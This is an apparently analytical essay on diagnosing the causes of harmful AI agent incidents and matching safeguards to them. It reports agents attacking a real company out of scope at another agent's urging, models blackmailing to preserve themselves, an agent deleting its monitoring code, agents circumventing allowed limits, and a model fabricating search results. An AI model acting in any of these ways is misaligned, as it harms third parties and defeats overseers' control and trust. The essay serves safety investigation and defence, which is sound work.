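The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. OpenAI reports that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent paused after noting that its task did not cover attacking a real company. Another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues say that agents may have interpreted such requests as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior.

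Investigators therefore need to run the test on each agent separately. They can rerun the receiving agent without the other agent's message, then rerun the sender without whatever it had read. If only the receiver's behaviour changes, the fault began with the sender. Rerunning the whole group could show that an email or message led to the harm, but not which agents would have caused harm without it.

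### Does the cause matter if the damage is the same?

The Next Web (2026) objects that the distinction is little comfort to a victim. In the blackmail experiments, it points out, the output and the harm are the same whether a model has a real urge to preserve itself or only imitates one. The objection is right about the damage and the first response to it. A company whose agent has leaked its payroll file has to stop the agent, revoke its credentials and tell the people affected, whatever the cause.

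The cause of a leak matters when a company decides whether to switch the agent back on. If a hostile email was the whole cause, the company can block similar messages and restrict where the agent may send files. If the agent leaks the file in 12 of 50 runs without the email, blocking messages won't prevent those leaks. Someone then has to change the task or the model, and other customers who use the same model may have the same problem.

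*If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes a similar argument about an agent that deletes its monitoring code. If the agent was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough. If it was deliberately avoiding oversight, it may find a way around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive controls. The post lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations, so treating every incident as deliberate would waste effort.

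The cause also affects what an investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. These questions would be mostly irrelevant to a leak that began with a stranger's email and stops when the email is removed.

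### Does "intent" mean anything for a model?

Another objection, raised in a reader's comment under *Why did my model do that*, is that a language model may have no definite intent to discover. On this view, a situation activates one pattern of reasoning or another, and the useful question is how easily changes to the situation disrupt that pattern.

Much of the distinction holds despite this objection, because it doesn't depend on intent. An investigator can compare how often an agent sends the payroll file with and without a certain email in its input. This doesn't require deciding whether the model wanted anything, just as an engineer can find out which input makes a program crash without asking what the program wanted.

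Intent matters more for separating overreach from an aim acquired in training. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful act misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm. By that definition, many of the Hugging Face agents were misaligned because they recognised that the attack was out of scope, even though their aim came from the assigned task. The incident would instead be overreach, with a contribution from training, if classified by where the aim came from. Because the same events can be classified either way, anyone comparing incident counts needs to know which definition each count uses.

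The post accepts that models may not have coherent, human-like motives, and that one part of a model might drive an action while another represents it as wrong. It therefore treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations. "Kimi avoids tedious work" counts as a motive if it correctly predicts that the model will cheat less when there is less to fix. There is little reason to base a remedy on a supposed motive that predicts nothing beyond the incident that suggested it.

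### Which safeguards work against which cause

Limits on what an agent can do apply whatever its reason for acting. An agent can't use a credential for one repository to access others, whether its request comes from a planted instruction, an overambitious plan or a learned goal. Safeguards that look for text planted by an outsider work only against hijacking.

| Safeguard | Hijacking | Overreach | Aim acquired in training |
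|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandboxes and network limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A check on each risky action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Live monitoring that can stop a run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing prompts from links, and scanning skills | Yes | No | No |
| Training to ignore planted instructions | Yes | No | No |
| Keeping outside text away from the planning model | Yes | No | No |
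| Testing whether outside content caused an action | Yes | No | No |
| Clear limits and solvable tasks | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Training in good conduct as an agent | Sometimes | Often | Yes |

"Yes" means a safeguard addresses the cause, not that it always works. An agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task may test a barrier repeatedly, as the AISI and OpenAI agents did, so a slightly too broad permission matters more. AISI says that in several cases, whether the worst outcome happened depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It now plans to tighten network controls for these tests and add monitoring that can block an action during a run.

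Some defences against hijacking apply the idea behind the rerun test while the agent is working. *CausalArmor* (2026) checks whether a sensitive action, such as sending or writing data, stems from the user's request or from untrusted content. *AgentSentry* (2026) reruns a step under controlled conditions to check whether newly received content is driving the next action. *AttriGuard* (2026) separates tool calls that the user's task justifies from those that depend on outside content more than the task warrants. A harmful call that comes from the model's own training fits neither category, so a system built to catch calls driven by outside content could let it through.

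Clear limits help with overreach but don't always prevent it. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, so an explicit rule might have helped. OpenAI told the agents in its test which weakness they were allowed to use, but they spent days trying to get around that rule. Giving agents a way to abandon an impossible task may help more, because OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved as intended.

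A fix for a harmful aim acquired in training can look more effective than it is. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations very similar to those in the test, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and seemed to carry over better to unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

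Removing the parameter that AgentForger used closed that route for every attacker. But a model that scores perfectly on a blackmail test may still act harmfully in another situation, especially if it has trained on similar tests.

A safeguard against hijacking can also make an agent look as if it has harmful goals of its own. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing false, damaging claims about Anthropic, and made up different results. This looked like deception to protect the company. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had learned in training to ignore prompt injections and had taken the claims for one.
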